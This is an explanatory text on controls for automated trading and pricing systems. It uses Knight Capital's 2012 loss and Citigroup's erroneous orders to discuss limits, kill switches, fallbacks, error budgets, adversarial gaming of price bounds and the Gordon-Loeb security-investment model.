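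Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

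From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Installing it in stages gave little protection, presumably because no orders carried the flag until the exchange's programme began on 1 August. That morning, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

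In terms of the formula, Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes and lost about $115 on each. The table shows which controls could have stopped the failure and when.

| Time | What happened | Control that could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician missed the eighth server | A second person's check, or an automatic comparison of the code on all eight servers |
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sent the first of 97 internal e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | An alarm that somebody had to resolve before trading began |
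| 9:30, first seconds | The eighth server ordered more shares than customers had asked for | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| 9:30, first seconds | An internal account passed its limit of $2 million | An automatic stop linked to that limit |
| Soon after 9:30 | Senior staff saw the positions growing | A kill switch, with clear rules for using it |
| Before about 10:15 | Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers | A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards |

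The e-mails gave Knight 89 minutes to prevent the loss entirely, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The $2 million limit would have been the most effective control after the market opened. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so at that pace the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Even a total loss of that $2 million would have been less than 0.5% of the actual loss. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router. Its monitoring tool did not display the limits either, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from other sources, so an automatic stop at $2 million might have caused some false alarms.

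Disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, based on the average rate of loss. The true figure would probably have been lower, because trading sped up later, when staff removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers. The flag was still on, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. It would not have helped much anyway, because the error was in the quantity and most of the affected stocks moved by less than 9.5%. A system that places orders therefore needs limits on quantity as well as price.

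### The market access rule

Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under the US market access rule, and it paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC (2013)). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost in the failure.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule for brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection. A firm's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that

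- exceed limits on credit or capital that the firm set in advance, counting all its orders together,
- have a clearly wrong price or size, one by one or over a short period, or
- appear to be duplicates.

The firm must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

According to the SEC, Knight had no adequate check between its router and the market, and no firm-wide limit that could stop orders. Its written description of its controls was incomplete. Its reviewers had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the SEC did not accept this as certifying compliance.

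Some firms still make similar mistakes. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, says in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that some firms set limits too high for their business, exempted certain types of order from price checks, or relied on several separate controls without considering their combined effect. Others failed to make sure that temporary limit increases expired, or let an exchange set their limits for them.

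Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was more positive in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which found adequate controls on outgoing orders at all ten trading firms. But at some of them, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and compliance staff did not understand them well. The FCA required two firms to attest that they would make improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued a briefing because national supervisors were treating such controls differently.

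### Citigroup's $444 billion order

A firm can have many controls and still let an absurd order through. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, explains what each control did.

Citigroup used hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which a trader can. One trader's order produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed the soft blocks without scrolling through them, which the system allowed.

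Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks. They stopped $255 billion of the order, but the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, according to the FCA. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order, although its equivalent desk in New York did. The London desk's limit for any single stock in the order was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million.

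The people monitoring trades did not catch the error either. One team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team, covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 alerts about orders above the normal maximum. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes.

By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the order it had received. It was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, and this slow pace protected Citigroup better than the hundreds of warnings did. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

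### Price bounds and limits on quantity

A price bound must not depend on the output it checks. If a retailer sets its minimum at 80% of the model's recommended price, a bad recommendation lowers the minimum too. A fixed minimum, or one based on the last price a person approved, avoids this problem. A limit on how fast a price can change is not enough on its own. If the price may fall by at most 10% a day, a persistent error can still take it from 30 to below 10 in eleven days.

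Price bounds sometimes block correct prices. In the earlier example where a competitor closes and the shop's demand rises to 180 − 2p, the best price is 50. With a maximum price of 36, the shop would make a profit of 2,808 a day instead of 3,200. If prices keep reaching a bound, somebody should check whether the market has changed.

If the model outputs a price just outside the range, such as 24.80 when the minimum is 25, the system can reasonably charge 25. If the model outputs 1, it is probably broken, and there is no reason to think 25 is the right price. The system should then stop using the model for that product and alert somebody.

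Limits on speed and total exposure work even when nobody has noticed an error. Suppose the retailer allows at most 120 sales an hour at prices more than 10% below normal. With a minimum price of 25, it can lose at most 600 an hour on these sales. But if it sells 1,000 products and each has its own limit, a fault that affects all of them could cost 600,000 an hour, so it also needs a limit for the whole business.

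These limits should count transactions still in progress. Knight's position limits ignored orders it had sent to exchanges but not yet completed. At Knight's average pace, a two-second delay in counting orders would have let through another $5 million. A system that splits a large order into small ones should check the total as well as each piece, because each piece can look normal even when the total is far too large.

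### Automatic stops and the kill switch

An automatic stop suspends a pricing system when a measurement passes a set limit. Suppose the retailer stops automatic pricing of a product when more than 60 units sell in a minute. If customers arrive independently at an average rate of 40 a minute, chance alone will trigger the stop nearly twice a day. Requiring two such minutes in a row reduces this to less than once a year, but lets a real error run for an extra minute. That minute costs about 300 per incident with a minimum price of 25 and 60 sales a minute, which is well worth paying to avoid the false alarms.

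A kill switch lets a person stop all automated pricing or trading at once. It should work even if the pricing system has frozen, so it needs its own connection to the website or exchange. It must also cancel orders that are waiting to execute. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

The company has to decide in advance what its stop switch will do. If the switch only freezes prices, a product mistakenly priced at 10 stays at 10. The switch has to replace the wrong price or take the product off sale.

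Stopping only half of a transaction can also cause a loss. In May 2018, Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not notice the rejected sale until the market had closed. The bank had bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, which pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. An automatic stop should therefore treat linked orders as a unit.

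Staff may hesitate to stop a system because doing so will certainly lose sales and the suspected error may be harmless. If the retailer's unit cost is 10, it earns 800 a minute on the product, so an unnecessary ten-minute stop costs 8,000. If a reasonable substitute price takes effect immediately, the stop costs almost nothing, and staff can stop the system at the first sign of trouble.

### Fallback, rollback and review

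The substitute is called a fallback. For a shop, the last good price is often enough. When demand in the earlier example fell to 80 − 2p, keeping the price at 30 cost the shop only 50 a day, so it could wait a week for a repair. A hotel's prices go out of date faster, and a trading firm cannot safely quote yesterday's price. The firm's best fallback is usually to stop trading, although it still has to manage its existing positions.

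A fallback can fail if its data are old or wrong. FINRA recommends choosing substitute reference data in advance. For example, if the best current market quote is missing, a price check could use the last sale or the previous day's closing price. Each substitute should have a maximum age. In October 2011, nine months before its larger failure, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster test when the market opened on Monday.

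A rollback restores an earlier version of the system. The company should stop the faulty version first, then restore the code, parameters and settings together. Knight restored old code but kept a new setting that activated it. A company should practise rollbacks, because an old version may not work with new data or new software around it.

A rollback does not reverse the sales already made, and the records of those sales can cause another error. Suppose customers paid 10, but the retailer's log still lists a price of 30. A model retrained on that log would overestimate demand at 30 and might raise the price. The retailer should correct the log before retraining.

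After an incident, the company should ask which other faults could have the same effect. Knight responded to the 2011 loss by limiting the hours in which that system could run, stopping its quotes after a trade and adding a line to a checklist. The SEC criticised these measures as too narrow because they would only prevent a repeat of the same problem. Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. If it had, it might have put a limit on SMARS in time.

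### Why error budgets can mislead

Reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large computer services running, starts from the idea that perfect reliability is not worth its cost. A company therefore sets a target, such as answering 99.99% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.01% is its error budget. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on the subject, gives the example of a service with this target and 2.5 million requests a day, which can fail to answer up to 250 of them.

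The budget settles a common dispute between developers, who want to release new features, and engineers, who want stability. Developers can keep releasing as long as some of the quarter's budget is left. Once failures have used it up, the team pauses releases and makes the system more reliable. If the target is for 99.999% of requests to succeed and one incident causes 0.0002% to fail, that incident uses a fifth of the budget.

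This works well when failures cost about the same. In Google's example, raising a service's availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth 0.09% of its $1 million revenue, or $900, but only if every request has equal value. Suppose the service handles a million requests worth $1 each, so the improvement prevents 900 failures. If one of them is a pricing error that costs $50,000, the improvement is worth more than fifty times as much.

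Knight's failure began with 212 customer orders, few enough to fit within a daily budget of 250 failures, but the loss averaged more than $2 million per order. A wrong price may not count as a failure, because a server that quickly returns a price of 1 has answered the request successfully.

A pricing system can have a budget in money instead. If the retailer allows losses of 10,000 a quarter from pricing errors, an incident that costs 600 uses 6% of it. But one that costs 36,000 exceeds the budget at once, and pausing releases afterwards does not recover the money. The retailer therefore also needs an automatically enforced limit on the loss from any single incident.

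Google's reliability leaders accept this limitation in USENIX's *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, which says that some losses, such as privacy breaches, must never happen and so have an error budget of zero. To prevent them, Google looks for hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Knight was in a hazardous state as soon as a server with the old code could receive the reused flag, before any bad order went out.

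Engineers using the method consider how each action a control can take could be unsafe. A control may fail to act, do the wrong thing, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or act for too long or too briefly. The retailer's automatic stop could fail to trigger, stop the wrong product, trigger only after the stock has sold out, or lift before anybody has fixed the price. Google reports that such analyses took weeks of engineers' time and found hundreds of possible problems before any of them caused an outage.

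A control also depends on the information it receives. In 2021 a Google program that reduces unused computing quotas received figures that were far too low for a critical service. It worked as designed and scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the system sent no alert about the pending cut, and a major outage followed. A shop that holds suspicious prices for review can make the same mistake if nobody receives the list of held prices.

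### Is an attack just another fault?

Limits and stops respond to effects, so arguably they work against an attack just as they do against any other fault. A minimum price of 25 blocks a price of 1 whether it came from a typing error, a software bug or a criminal. The company doesn't have to foresee every kind of attack or identify the cause before it acts. If someone had deliberately installed the old code on Knight's eighth server, a stop at $2 million would have worked just as well.

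However, an attacker who knows the minimum can keep the price at 26, which the controls allow, whereas an accident might set it low enough to trigger an alarm. The retailer then loses 4 on each sale, or 160 a minute, and after 225 minutes it has lost 36,000, as much as in the original example. To limit such losses, the retailer needs controls that add up small deviations over days or weeks, such as a cap on the total discount it gives on each product.

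Attackers can also trigger a stop. A rival needs only 21 extra orders a minute to push the retailer's sales above 60. If the stop takes the product off sale, the retailer loses 800 a minute, perhaps on its busiest day. If the retailer switches to a fallback price instead, the rival gains much less, but attackers can exploit the fallback too. When demand has risen and the best price is 50, forcing the earlier shop back to 30 costs it 800 a day. Counting only paid orders towards the stop would make the attack more expensive, although the rival might still return the goods for a refund.

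A third problem is that the model and its fallback may use the same data. Suppose each gives a wrong price on 1 day in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 day in 10,000. If every error comes from a shared sales feed, both are wrong on 1 day in 100, and the fallback adds no protection. Shared data can also cause accidental failures, for example when several weather feeds rely on one sensor, but an attacker will look for the shared source. False sales records can't change a fixed price that a person approved, though a fixed price is cruder than a formula based on recent sales.

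The cause of the error also matters after the system has stopped, because restarting after an attack may give the attacker another attempt. A company can fix a bug and restart, but after an attack it has to find out how the attacker gained access, preserve the evidence and decide which data it can still trust. Limits on prices do not protect against model theft, which can harm the owner without producing a wrong price.

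The argument is right that staff should use the first few minutes to stop the loss before they look for its cause, but it is wrong about how to set the limits. Past errors can show how often accidents will pass a limit, but they are little help in predicting what somebody who studies the limit and adapts will do.

### How much protection is worth buying?

Under the assumptions of Gordon and Loeb's (2002) model, a company should never spend more on security than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without that spending. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) summarises the original model and extends it to attacks that come in clusters.

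Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a pricing failure that would cost 1 million. Its expected loss, L, is 100,000 a year. If it spends z on protection, and every additional unit of spending removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, then

total cost = L × e^(−kz) + z

where k measures how effective the spending is. The total is lowest when the last unit spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one unit. This happens at

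z = ln(kL) / k

The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss L, is ln(kL) / (kL). This share peaks at 1/e when kL equals e, about 2.72. With an expected loss of 100,000, the company would then spend 36,788 and reduce the expected loss to the same amount, for a total cost of 73,576.

If protection is more effective, the company needs less of it. With kL at 10, it should spend 23,026, which reduces the expected loss to 10,000. If kL is below 1, protection costs more than it saves, so the company should buy none. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves that relate spending to risk. One has this shape for any given starting risk, and the 37% limit holds for both.

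The model also shows that the greatest risks do not always deserve the most money. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) explains that a well-protected system may gain too little from further spending. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) notes that the most vulnerable information may cost too much to protect.

#### When the 37% limit fails

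The limit depends on how risk falls as spending rises. Suppose a control costs 90,000 to install fully and removes an expected loss of 100,000, while partial installation removes a proportional share. Each unit spent then saves about 1.11, so the company should spend the full 90,000, or 90% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's families of curves exclude this case because the benefit of further spending always declines in them and the risk never reaches zero. Willemson (2006) constructed an example that meets their general conditions but justifies spending 50% of the expected loss, and showed that slightly looser conditions allow almost 100%.

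The model also assumes a fixed chance of attack, although attackers respond to defences and possible profits. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that the defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. In the example above, that loss is 1 million, while the Gordon-Loeb limit is about 37,000. A company facing determined attackers should therefore not treat 37% as a ceiling.

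Other assumptions fit pricing systems poorly. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) points out that the model covers one asset over one period and ignores connections between systems. The model also assumes that spending reduces the chance of a loss but not its size, whereas price bounds and automatic stops mainly reduce the size.

#### Rare, very large losses

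For a loss like Knight's, the main difficulty is estimating the probability. If a firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $460 million, its expected annual loss is $4.6 million and the 37% limit is about $1.7 million. If the chance is 0.1%, the limit is about $170,000. The firm can hardly use its own history to tell which case it is in, because twenty years without such a loss would happen 82% of the time at the higher risk and 98% at the lower.

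The model also assumes that a company is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a 1% chance of losing $460 million as bad as a certain loss of $4.6 million. Few companies should be risk-neutral about a loss that large, because it might destroy them. Knight's loss left it with too little capital, and its parent company merged with another trading firm less than a year later.

A company can avoid some of this guesswork by calculating how likely a loss would have to be for a control to pay for itself. If linking the $2 million limit to the router had cost Knight $1 million and prevented nearly the whole loss, it would have been worth buying if the chance of the loss was above about 1 in 460. Knight had already set the limit, so the link might well have cost less than $1 million.
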